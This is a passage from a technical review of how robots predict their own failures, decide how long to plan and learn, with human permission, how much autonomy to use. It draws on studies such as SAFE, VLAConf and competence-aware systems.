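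Zollo and Zemel proposed two corrections, neither of which changes the robot's movements. The first is a prompt ensemble, in which a language model rephrases the instruction in 20 ways and the monitor averages the policy's confidence over all versions. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. The other policies improved less, and MolmoAct got slightly worse on two of the four measures.

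The other correction rescales each movement dimension separately, because calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions:

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \sigma(\alpha_d\, c_d + \beta_d)$$

Here $c_d$ is the confidence for dimension $d$, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ are fitted to past outcomes. In some cases, correcting each dimension separately gave almost 20% less calibration error than a single correction for the overall confidence.

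### Good calibration without any warning

A monitor can have low calibration error and still be unable to tell which runs will fail. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a predictor that outputs the policy's average success rate for every run. Its calibration error was 0.017, the lowest of the four methods compared, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than guessing.

Movement confidence has the same weakness on OpenVLA. *SAFE* tested four versions of it, with AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.54. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, repeated the test with their own recordings and got balanced accuracies between 0.49 and 0.53. The signal was better on π0-FAST, another VLA, where the best version reached an AUROC of 0.69 on tasks held out from the monitors' training.

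### How SAFE reads the hidden states

The SAFE monitor takes the vectors that the VLA's final layer produces just before they become a movement. It combines them into one vector per step, $e_t$, for example by averaging. A small recurrent network reads these vectors in order and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. A simpler version scores each step on its own and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_i))$$

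where $g$ is a network with two layers. Both versions add less than a millisecond per step.

To train the monitor, the researchers ran each VLA on several tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure. The recurrent network learns to output 1 at every step of a failed run and 0 at every step of a successful one. To test whether the monitor worked on new tasks, the researchers left some out of training, such as three of the ten LIBERO tasks, and repeated the experiment with different tasks left out.

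LIBERO ends a successful run as soon as the task is complete but lets a failed run continue to the time limit, so a monitor could perfectly separate successes from failures just by counting steps. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers scored all runs of a task at the same step, set by the length of the shortest run.

The table gives AUROCs for the recurrent version and two alternatives, "distance" and "movement confidence". "Distance" compares the hidden states with stored ones from successful and failed runs. "Movement confidence" is the best of the four versions. The π0 policies don't output probabilities for separate bins.

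| Policy and simulator | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Distance, unseen tasks | Movement confidence, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | – |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | – |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | – |

Simply measuring distances between hidden states worked nearly as well as the trained network in three of the four settings, so most of the useful information is evidently in the hidden states themselves. The unseen tasks were only moderately new because they used the same robots and simulators as the training tasks.

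Results on a real robot arm were much weaker. With 13 varied tasks, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on the unseen tasks. In simulation, failures of the same policy often looked alike, with the arm moving into odd positions outside the camera's view. The researchers suspect that failures on the real tasks varied more, leaving no common pattern to learn. Conformal thresholds set on seen tasks kept false alarms close to the chosen limit in only two of five test settings.

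### Finding the failure within a failed run

SAFE's labels are wrong for part of almost every failed run. A robot may pick up a carrot perfectly and then miss the bowl, but training treats the good grasp as a failure too. Park and colleagues developed a monitor, Hide-and-Seek, that also learns from whole-run labels but does not apply them to every step. It compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one, using the penalty

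$$\max\Bigl(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{failed}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{successful}}\Bigr)$$

The penalty disappears once the failed run's peak is higher by at least the margin $m$, so the network can learn at which step to place the peak. A second penalty treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

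The table gives balanced accuracy. The two real-robot rows use a different arm from the one in the SAFE experiments.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, recurrent, unseen | SAFE, simpler, unseen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen | Hide-and-Seek, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench simulator | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
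| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Hide-and-Seek did best on unseen tasks in every row. Much of this comes from how it uses the labels. When Park and colleagues applied each run's label to all of its steps and changed nothing else, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points on both LIBERO policies.

Scores also depend on the tasks. The simpler version of SAFE reached 0.80 and 0.88 on the two real-robot sets, much better than its results on the 13 varied tasks, although the measures and policies differ. On VLABench, Hide-and-Seek scored 14 percentage points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones. A score above 0.9 on a few related tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor will work on a robot that does varied tasks.

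### Turning hidden states into a probability

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek output scores, but a robot needs a probability to weigh the harm of failing against the burden of asking a human for help. VLAConf estimates a probability from the policy's hidden states, so it also works for policies such as π0.5 that don't produce probabilities over action bins.

It starts by measuring how familiar the current situation is from successful demonstrations. Each moment in the demonstrations gets a random label, a list of $d$ numbers that are each $+1$ or $-1$. A network then learns to predict the labels from the hidden states and the robot's joint readings. Because the labels are random, the best it can do for a situation that occurs $n$ times is to predict the average of the $n$ labels, $\bar{c}$. Random labels cancel out as $n$ grows:

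$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\lVert \bar{c} \rVert^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

A situation that occurs once scores 1, and one that occurs 100 times scores about 0.01. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after lifting. A formula with two adjustable numbers, fitted to labelled successes and failures, then converts the scores so far into a probability of success.

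Huang and colleagues compared VLAConf with simpler methods on π0.5 in LIBERO. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate every time | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear classifier on hidden states | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
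| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

VLAConf ranked failures best, but its probabilities were only slightly better than the linear classifier's. Much of its advantage came from the step number. Without the step number, its Brier score was 0.088, close to that of the constant guess. A monitor can legitimately use the step number, but because failed LIBERO runs last longer, the number would partly reveal the outcome if the monitor judged each run at its own halfway point.

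VLAConf took 65 milliseconds per estimate on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, while the prompt ensemble took 713. In another test, briefly handing control to an expert policy in the riskiest 10% of runs raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%. The same handover in a random 9% of runs raised it to only 89.7%. However, Huang and colleagues picked the riskiest runs by looking at complete recordings, which a robot can't do during a run.

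Over 151 real-robot runs, VLAConf had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. The robot succeeded in 48 of 50, 43 of 53 and 24 of 48 runs, respectively. Predicting those success rates for every run would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250, which is better on all three tasks. The comparison slightly favours the constant guess, because nobody knows the exact rates in advance, but it gives no evidence that VLAConf's probabilities were useful in these runs.

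### Training the policy to be less confident when it fails

Researchers can also train a policy so that its confidence in its movements predicts whether it will succeed. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) does this for OpenVLA by training a small set of added weights. The training pairs a moment from a successful run with one from a failed run of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. It penalises the policy unless its confidence is at least 0.2 higher in the successful run. Low confidence then serves as the alarm, without a second network.

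Godwin tested the original and retrained policies on 100 LIBERO starting positions, averaging the AUROC at steps 130 and 260. The original policy's confidence scored 0.449, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the retrained policy's scored 0.739. A linear classifier that read the original policy's hidden states scored 0.644. The 95% interval for the difference between the retrained policy and the linear classifier ran from −0.01 to 0.20, so it's unclear which predicts failure better.

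The retrained policy also succeeded less often, in 55% of runs on average instead of 58%. Three repeats of the training gave 58, 54 and 53 successes out of 100. Such a small drop could be chance, but the retraining could plausibly have caused it. Lowering confidence throughout the end of a failed run also penalises any good movements in it, and changing the probabilities can change which movement the policy picks. On this evidence, the linear classifier is the safer choice because it does not change the policy.

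### Asking a model that watches the video

An outside judge needs only a recording and the instruction, so the same judge can work with any robot. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real-world and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures were not staged.

Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, was the best judge, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored 0.75. Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Each did worse than the general model it was built from, some slightly and others clearly. Newer general-purpose models may do better than any of these.

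After reading some of the errors, Navasardyan and colleagues concluded that the judges usually detect when a robot handles the wrong object but often miss a slipped grasp or an object released in the wrong place. Success on assembly tasks can depend on details that occupy only a few dozen pixels, such as whether a peg is fully seated, and no judge exceeded 0.60 on these tasks in the main comparison. When Gemini first marked the important part of the scene and then judged a recording cropped to that part, its average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Its assembly score rose from 0.567 to 0.591, which is still close to guessing.

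Navasardyan and colleagues also describe a bias towards declaring success when the evidence is unclear. In one video, an apple falls before it reaches a bowl, yet Gemma's written reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside. The evidence for this bias comes mainly from reading a small share of one model's errors. Two of the specialised detectors had the opposite bias and answered "failure" to almost everything. One, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. But about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored nearly as well.

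FailBench scores are not directly comparable with those of live monitors, because the FailBench judges see the whole attempt, while a live monitor has to decide before it ends. But SAFE and Hide-and-Seek had the advantage of learning from labelled runs of the policy they monitor, while the general-purpose judges had no robot training.

### Which of these counts as introspection?

Introspection ordinarily means learning about one's own state in a way that an outside observer can't. Robotics researchers use the word more loosely. In introspective perception, a second network predicts the robot's errors, often from the camera image alone, and it counts as introspective because the errors are the robot's own. By that standard, a video judge trained on one robot's failures would also be introspective.

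If an outside judge predicts that a robot will fail, the robot is not predicting its own failure in the ordinary sense. Movement confidence comes from inside the policy, but it concerns the next movement and is a poor guide to whether the whole run will succeed. A monitor that reads the policy's hidden states is closer to self-prediction, although the monitor is a second network. CalVLA removes that second network, so the policy itself estimates whether it will fail.

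It is still unclear whether hidden states contain any information about a coming failure that the video does not, because they encode the camera image among other things. In one of the SAFE examples, the hidden states moved into a region typical of failures when the robot dropped a pot, but a person watching would also have seen the pot fall.

Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek with a vision-language model that monitored the same OpenVLA runs live. Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 0.843 and took a millisecond per step, while the vision-language model had 0.712 and took 2.3 seconds. Park and colleagues conclude that hidden states carry a richer signal than images alone. But Hide-and-Seek had trained on labelled runs from the same policy, while the vision-language model worked from a prompt, and judging a single frame a failure was enough to mark the whole run as failed. A fairer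 test would train a video monitor on the same labelled runs and compare it with Hide-and-Seek on the same unseen tasks.

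## Can a robot judge the quality of its own planning?

A robot can often estimate whether more planning would improve its plan. However, it measures the improvement with its own model of the world, so a wrong model can make a bad plan look good. A robot that searches for a plan also has to decide how long to search before it moves, which is an example of metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning.

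### When is more planning worth the delay?

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, treated each computation as an action with a benefit and a cost. The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to make, minus the cost of the delay:

$$\text{value of computation} = \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{after}}] - Q_{\text{now}} - \text{cost of delay}$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the best plan found. The robot should keep planning while this value is positive.

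The rule suits an anytime planner, which quickly finds a usable plan and keeps improving it, so the robot can stop planning at any moment. For example, a delivery robot's first route might take 120 seconds to drive, and each further planning step might take five seconds.

| Planning steps | Driving time saved by the step | Driving time | Planning and driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 120 s | 120 s |
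| 1 | 30 s | 90 s | 95 s |
| 2 | 12 s | 78 s | 88 s |
| 3 | 4 s | 74 s | 89 s |
| 4 | 1 s | 73 s | 93 s |

The robot should stop after two steps, because the third costs five seconds and saves only four.

A real robot doesn't know the savings in advance, but it can estimate them from a performance profile, a record of how plan quality rose with planning time on past problems. The profile will mislead the robot if the current problem is unusual. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) instead predicts further improvement from the planner's progress on the current problem. A very simple version would assume that each saving is a fixed fraction of the one before. In the example, the second saving is 40% of the first, so the robot would expect the third step to save 4.8 seconds and would correctly stop.

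Looking only one step ahead can also make a robot stop planning too early. If the four steps saved 30, 2, 12 and 1 seconds, the second step would take longer than the time it saved, but the second and third together would take ten seconds and save 14. A robot that stopped after the first step would take 95 seconds in total, compared with 91 if it stopped after the third.

### Planning against a deadline

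Delay does no harm until it makes the robot late, so a fixed penalty per second is a poor model of a deadline. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that starts with several outline plans, such as different sequences of rooms to cross. It has to work out the exact movements for one of them and carry them out before the deadline. The robot doesn't know how long either step will take, so it has to decide which outline to spend its planning time on.

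Choosing the outline with the lowest average time can be a mistake. Suppose one outline takes 4 minutes in 70% of cases and 20 minutes in the rest, while another always takes 12. The first has the lower average, at 8.8 minutes, but it misses a 15-minute deadline in 30% of cases. Sung and colleagues' method, DP_Rerun, uses the full range of past times and chooses again at every time step.

DP_Rerun met the deadline in 67% and 70% of runs on two small test problems where some plans occasionally took very long. Choosing the lowest average time met the deadline in 34% of runs on both problems. But simply working on each outline in turn did almost as well as DP_Rerun on the first problem, at 59%, and equally well on the second.

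Sung and colleagues also simulated a PR2, a wheeled robot with arms, in two larger tasks. The table shows how often each method met the deadline in 100 runs.

| Method | Crossing offices | Moving objects to a worktop |
|---|---|---|
| DP_Rerun | 48% | 53% |
| Lowest average time | 43% | 48% |
| Tree search | 25% | 15% |
| Each outline in turn | 0% | 0% |

DP_Rerun's lead over the lowest average time could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Tree search, which simulates many possible ways to divide the planning time, did best on the small problems but badly on the larger ones, even with an average of 21 and 45 seconds of computation, because there were too many possibilities to explore. Metareasoning also takes computation, so a quick approximation can be better than a thorough method that runs out of time.

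### Choosing between reacting and planning

Some robots can also act without planning, by using a policy that chooses a movement immediately. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) describes a network that learns by trial and error when to use such a policy and when to make a short, medium or long plan. The network is trained to reach a goal in the least total time, and each planned step adds half a time unit of computation. The fast policy had learned from only half of the tasks, so it often failed on the rest.

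The network's inputs are the fast policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and the network's own previous choice, all recorded over the last four decisions. The uncertainty is measured from the outputs of four separately trained copies of the policy. The table gives the average time in five simulated tasks, including penalties for failing to finish.

| Task | Learned choice | Best fixed strategy | Always reacting | Share of decisions to react |
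|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) | 133.0 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) | 135.2 | 24% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) | 132.4 | 77% |
| Crossing a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) | 56.2 | 51% |
| Moving around obstacles | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) | 140.8 | 20% |

The learned choice was faster than every fixed strategy in all five tasks, though the margin varied widely. Self-assessment contributed to this speed. When Labiosa and Hanna removed the uncertainty score, the average time over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8, mostly because of the box-pushing task, where one wrong push can make the task impossible. Removing the memory of earlier observations raised the average more, to 43.5. The main comparison did not include a simple rule, such as planning whenever uncertainty passes a threshold,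 so these tests do not show whether a network was needed to make the choice.

The best choice also depends on how predictable the robot's movements are. When Labiosa and Hanna added small random errors to the movements, the robot chose to react in about 70% of its decisions, up from about 45%. The robot carries out each plan to the end without correcting it, so errors have more time to build up during a long plan.

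### When the planner's model is wrong

Labiosa and Hanna gave their planner a perfect model of the world, which real robots do not have. Suppose the delivery robot's map shows an open corridor that is now blocked by a locked door. The third planning step finds a route through the corridor, and the predicted driving time falls from 78 seconds to 40. By the stopping rule, this step was well worth the time it took, but the robot cannot follow the new route. More planning can therefore make the result worse, because a planner searching for the best-looking plan tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

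One response is to prepare for situations that the main planner cannot handle. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, 2019) describes a self-driving car with a main driving process and a set of exception handlers, each for one kind of problem, such as a blocked lane. The car estimates the probability that each problem is occurring and uses these estimates to decide which process should be in control. Svegliato and colleagues tested this approach in simulation and on a prototype car.

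A robot may also need to respond to a hazard without abandoning its task. In *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Svegliato, Basich and colleagues run several safety processes alongside the main task. Each process monitors one safety concern and can recommend changing how the robot acts. When recommendations conflict, another component chooses between them based on how severe the danger is and how much they would disrupt the task. They demonstrate this on a simulated planetary rover. Both designs depend on engineers anticipating the problem. For example, a car without a handler for a flooded road has no special response to one.

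### Checking the assumptions behind a plan

In 2023, Cao and colleagues published a more general check called assumption-alignment tracking. The designer lists the assumptions built into the robot's software and writes a small program, called a checker, to test each one while the robot runs. For example, a mapping program might depend on the camera image having little noise, and a motion controller might depend on the robot driving straight when commanded to. Other checkers measure progress, such as average speed or the share of the distance covered.

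The robot uses the results to correct its planner's estimate of the time remaining. It searches its past runs for the moments with the most similar checker results. For each, it calculates $\eta$, the actual remaining time divided by what the planner had expected. If $t$ is the time already used and $C$ is the planner's current estimate of the time remaining, the predicted total is

$$\hat{T} = t + \eta\, C$$

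Suppose the robot has used 40 seconds and its planner estimates 60 more. Three similar past moments have $\eta$ values of 1.2, 1.5 and 2, which give predicted totals of 112, 130 and 160 seconds. If the time limit is 150 seconds and the three moments count equally, the estimated probability of success is two thirds. In practice, moments more similar to the current one count for more.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three robots. The test runs differed from the training runs in ways that made them harder than repeats of familiar conditions.

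| Robot | Task | Training runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheeled robot | Drive to a charger | 82, in two mazes | 82, in two other mazes |
| Simulated robot on a grid | Reach a goal with few collisions | 1,650, with at most one wrong assumption | 1,500, with two wrong assumptions |
| Real robot arm (Sawyer) | Arrange nine blocks within five minutes | 30 | 30, with new starting layouts |

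The method separated successes from failures well in all three cases by the halfway point. Cao and colleagues plotted the AUROCs as curves but didn't list the values. For the wheeled robot, they also measured the correlation between completion time and the rate at which the method detected violated assumptions. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

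The assumption checkers gave useful predictions earlier than the progress checkers, particularly for the wheeled robot and the arm. These two robots had a camera view of their whole workspace, so they could detect many problems before their progress was affected. The grid robot sensed only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move around to find out that its map was wrong.

### Assumptions that nobody listed

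Cao and colleagues also changed the conditions during some runs, which exposed three weaknesses. The first was that no assumption checker covered repeated collisions. When they added walls near the grid robot's starting point, the robot began to hit them repeatedly. Without a checker for this, the prediction based on assumptions alone took about seven more steps to respond.

A checker can also fail, so the self-assessment itself needs to be assessed. In one run with the robot arm, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The checker that should have detected moving objects did not work properly, and the assumption-based prediction stayed optimistic for the full minute this went on. The progress checkers revealed the problem within 30 to 40 seconds, because the arm was not completing any moves. They respond more slowly to a change, but they can detect the effects of problems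 nobody anticipated.

The third weakness was lack of experience. Cao and colleagues damaged the wheeled robot's steering about twice as badly as in any training run, so that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot had no similar runs in its records, so it couldn't estimate the consequences and kept predicting success for a long time.

Writing the checkers is also a lot of work. The wheeled robot's own software took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took over 2,700. A smaller set of checkers can be enough, since checking only this robot's sensors gave nearly as good predictions as the full set. Some assumptions are hard to check. Cao and colleagues did not write a checker for the arm's camera calibration, because a calibration error is difficult to detect during a run.

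### Choosing the plan most likely to succeed

A robot can also use past outcomes to learn which plans tend to succeed, without a list of assumptions. *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) presents an agent that estimates its chance of success and uses the estimate to choose what to do. Valiente and Pilly built two versions and tested both in simulation.

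The first version controls a robot arm. It extends Dreamer-v3, a system that learns a world model and uses imagined experience to train its policy, with a network that predicts whether and how soon the task will succeed. The agent imagines ten steps ahead. At each step, it shifts the internal state $s$ that its policy receives in the direction that most increases predicted success:

$$s \leftarrow s + \beta\, \nabla_s \sum_{i=1}^{5} \psi_i(s)$$

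Here $\psi_1$ to $\psi_5$ are the predicted probabilities of success within five successive time limits, and $\beta$ sets the size of the shift. The policy then chooses a movement for the altered state.

After training on ten tasks, the agent had 20 attempts at each of ten new ones and kept learning during those attempts. MUSE solved seven of the new tasks, and ordinary Dreamer-v3 solved none. MUSE's success predictions had an AUROC of 0.95. This figure combines predictions from all ten tasks, so a predictor could score well by identifying the tasks the agent usually failed, even if it couldn't predict which attempts at a given task would fail.

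The second version uses a language model to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. At each step, the model writes five possible continuations, and a separate network scores each one by estimating how likely it is to lead to success. The agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring continuation. In one example, the agent had found a bowl it needed to clean. A continuation that went on to the sink scored 0.87, while two that picked up the bowl again scored 0.63 and 0.64.

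Valiente and Pilly tested this version on 134 new tasks, before and after five practice attempts at each. They compared it with ReAct, which prompts a language model to reason before it acts, and Reflexion, which also has the model write itself notes after each attempt.

| Agent | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 84% | 90% |
| Reflexion | 45% | 51% |
| ReAct | 35% | 35% |

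It is unclear how much of MUSE's advantage comes from self-assessment. Before practice, its success predictions had an AUROC of only 0.66, yet it already succeeded almost twice as often as Reflexion. MUSE's language model had received further training on successful runs, which could explain much of the difference. Practice raised the AUROC to 0.93, but its success rate rose by only six percentage points, the same gain that Reflexion made without a success predictor. MUSE had less room to improve, so its gain may have been harder to achieve.

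## How can a robot learn how much autonomy to use?

A robot can learn how much autonomy to use by recording when people approve, refuse or override its actions, and choosing the form of human involvement with the lowest expected cost. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot four levels of autonomy, rather than only a choice between continuing alone and asking for help. At the manual level, a person performs the action. At the verified level, the robot asks first and acts only if the person approves. At the supervised level, the robot acts while a person watches and can take over. At the unsupervised level, the robot acts without human involvement.

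Basich and colleagues call a robot that plans with these levels a competence-aware system. It chooses a level for each action as it plans the whole task. A delivery robot might drive down a corridor alone, ask before opening a door, and take a longer route to avoid a road crossing where someone would have to take over.

### Three models and a rule for each level

The planner combines three models. The domain model describes the task: the situations the robot can be in, its possible actions, the penalty assigned to each action, and the probability of each result. The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy and which of them the robot may use for each action in each situation. The human-feedback model gives the probability of each response from the person, the burden that helping places on them, and the likely result when they take over.

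Basich and colleagues assume that the domain model is correct from the start, so the robot does not learn how often its actions work. It learns the feedback model, which describes how people respond to its actions, from four signals: approval, refusal, override and no response.

The table shows how the robot calculates the probability that an action in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. $T(s')$ is this probability when the robot acts, and $\tau(s')$ is the probability when the person acts.

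| Level | Possible signals | Probability of reaching $s'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | None | $\tau(s')$ |
| Verified | Approval, refusal | $P(\text{approval})\,T(s') + P(\text{refusal})\,[s'=s]$ |
| Supervised | Override, no response | $P(\text{no override})\,T(s') + P(\text{override})\,\tau(s')$ |
| Unsupervised | None | $T(s')$ |

The term $[s'=s]$ is 1 if the situation stays the same and 0 otherwise. It is needed because a refusal leaves the robot where it was. Suppose a robot opens a door in 90% of attempts, a person always succeeds, and the person overrides the robot 20% of the time. Under supervision, the probability that the door opens is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1$, or 92%.

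A longer journal version, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022; in print 2023), changes two of these rules. The robot carries out an approved action under supervision, so the person can still step in. A person who happens to be present can also override the robot at the unsupervised level.

The planner keeps track of the autonomy level it used for the previous action, because someone who is already watching may be less likely to override the next action than someone who has just looked up. Designers can also add a small penalty for each change of level so that the robot switches back and forth less often.

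### Choosing a level for a door

An invented example shows how the costs determine the level. Suppose it costs 8 for a person to open a door. Asking for approval costs 2, plus 1 if the person approves and the robot opens the door, or 8 if the person refuses and has to open it. Supervision costs 2, plus 10 if the person overrides the robot. Let $p$ be the probability that the person approves, and assume that it is also the probability that the person doesn't override. The expected costs are:

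$$\text{manual} = 8, \qquad \text{verified} = 2 + p + 8(1-p) = 10 - 7p, \qquad \text{supervised} = 2 + 10(1-p) = 12 - 10p$$

| Probability of approval or no override | Manual | Verified | Supervised | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 8.6 | 10 | Manual |
| 50% | 8 | 6.5 | 7 | Verified |
| 90% | 8 | 3.7 | 3 | Supervised |

Manual opening is best when $p$ is below 2/7, verified opening when $p$ is between 2/7 and 2/3, and supervised opening when $p$ is above 2/3. Asking is worthwhile in the middle range because a refusal takes less effort than an override. When the person almost always agrees, the robot can save effort by not asking.

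If the domain model predicts that the robot can open the door, the unsupervised level has a very low cost at any value of $p$, and a robot that considered only expected cost would always choose it. The robot doesn't use that level because the autonomy model doesn't yet permit it.

### Asking permission to try a new level

Designers choose the levels of autonomy a new robot may use. Some limits are permanent. For example, the law may forbid a car to drive itself in a school zone, or designers may forbid it to hand control to a drowsy driver. Other limits are temporary, and designers can lift them as people gain experience with the robot. Basich and colleagues recommend strict limits where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones where the consequences would be minor. Very strict limits can prevent the robot from ever finding the best level, while very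 loose ones let it act unsafely and slow its learning.

A robot that has never worked under supervision has no data on how often people would override it, so it has to explore. Because ordinary trial and error could be dangerous, Basich and colleagues use gated exploration, in which a person must approve a new level of autonomy before the robot tries it.

The robot considers the levels it already has and those next to them, and picks one at random, favouring those with a lower expected cost $q$:

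$$P(\text{level } l) = \frac{e^{-q(l)}}{\sum_{l'} e^{-q(l')}}$$

Suppose a new robot is only permitted to use the manual and verified levels at doors. It has no feedback yet, so it sets $p$ at 50%, which gives expected costs of 8 for manual, 6.5 for verified and 7 for supervised. By this formula, it picks the supervised level about 33% of the time. Since that level isn't permitted, the robot asks a person for permission to use it. If the person agrees, the robot adds the level to its permitted list.

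Basich and colleagues call a robot level-safe if it can use only the levels of autonomy that the person would allow. They prove that a robot that starts level-safe stays level-safe under gated exploration. The proof doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids harm, because it would still hold if the person wrongly allowed the robot to cross a busy road alone.

### Does the robot end up at the right level?

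Basich and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback, the robot will eventually use the most efficient level of autonomy for every action in every situation. They call this level-optimality. The robot's initial guesses about the person don't affect the result, but the proof depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that the person is consistent, giving the same response to the same request apart from rare errors. Another is that the probability of each response stays fixed, but people change their minds as they watch a robot work. Basich and colleagues argue that opinions will eventually settle if the robot's abilities stay the same, and they suggest a training phase to speed this up. A software update could change those abilities and unsettle people's opinions again.

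The robot must also keep encountering every situation. In practice, a robot that has found a good route stops visiting other places, so it may never learn the best level of autonomy for them.

Finally, the person must be willing to permit the best level and every level on some path to it. For example, if nobody is available to watch a warehouse robot at night, the manager might still accept unsupervised work. But a robot that can move up only one level at a time would get stuck at the verified level, because the next level requires someone to watch it.

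### What the simulations found

Basich and colleagues first simulated a delivery robot on a campus with road crossings and doors. The doors were blue, green or red, and the meaning of each colour varied between buildings. The robot had to learn from feedback which doors it was allowed to open. At first, it could use only the manual and verified levels of autonomy at obstacles.

When the robot repeated the same delivery, by episode 150 it was using the best level of autonomy in almost 100% of the situations that could arise under its current plan. This took about 275 feedback signals. Across all situations, including those it no longer visited, the share levelled off at about 90%. With random deliveries, the robot was using the best level in about 95% of all situations by episode 150 and nearly 100% by episode 450, after about 375 signals. Each result is an average over ten trials.

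The next table shows the share of actions at each level when the delivery stayed the same.

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot used verification and supervision while it was learning, then stopped using them. In the 2022 simulated driving tests, the person's rules guaranteed this outcome because the best level was always manual or unsupervised. The door example helps explain why. If a person is consistent and the robot can identify everything that affects their decision, $p$ is close to 0 or 1, so the robot has little reason to ask. The intermediate levels are most useful when the robot can't predict the person's response or when the person won't permit unsupervised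 work. These simulations therefore did not show whether the system can settle on an intermediate level when that level is best.

In one of the 2022 tests, Basich and colleagues simulated a car on a road map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. Over 100 trips, their car needed less and less human intervention, while a car that always drove under supervision needed it at a steady rate. Their car also changed its routes to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads often led to interventions. CPIP also plans routes to avoid problems, but it predicts perception errors instead of human responses.

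The car reached the best level in all reachable situations with each of four simulated people. Three followed fixed rules 80%, 90% or 100% of the time and otherwise responded at random. The least consistent of these three had to give about twice as many signals as the other two. The fourth person started at 60% and improved by ten percentage points per trip, which made little difference to the speed of learning. That person became fully consistent after four trips, so this was an easy test of how the system copes with changing opinions.

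Software also simulated the person in gated exploration. It let the robot operate unsupervised when the estimated chance of an override fell below 15% for ordinary navigation, or below 5% for using the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. A real person would have to judge the risk with less precise information.

### Competence that depends on the person

Competence usually means how likely a robot is to complete a task. Basich and colleagues define it as the cheapest level of autonomy for an action, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds:

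$$\text{competence}(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q(s,a,l)$$

Here $q(s,a,l)$ is the expected total cost of taking action $a$ at autonomy level $l$ in situation $s$ and planning optimally afterwards. Competence therefore depends on the robot and the person together.

Suppose a robot can open every door safely, but its supervisor wrongly believes that it will break them and overrides it 80% of the time. With the costs above, manual opening has the lowest cost, so the robot's competence at opening doors is by definition the lowest level of autonomy. If a better-informed supervisor takes over and never overrides the robot, its competence rises immediately, although the robot itself hasn't changed.

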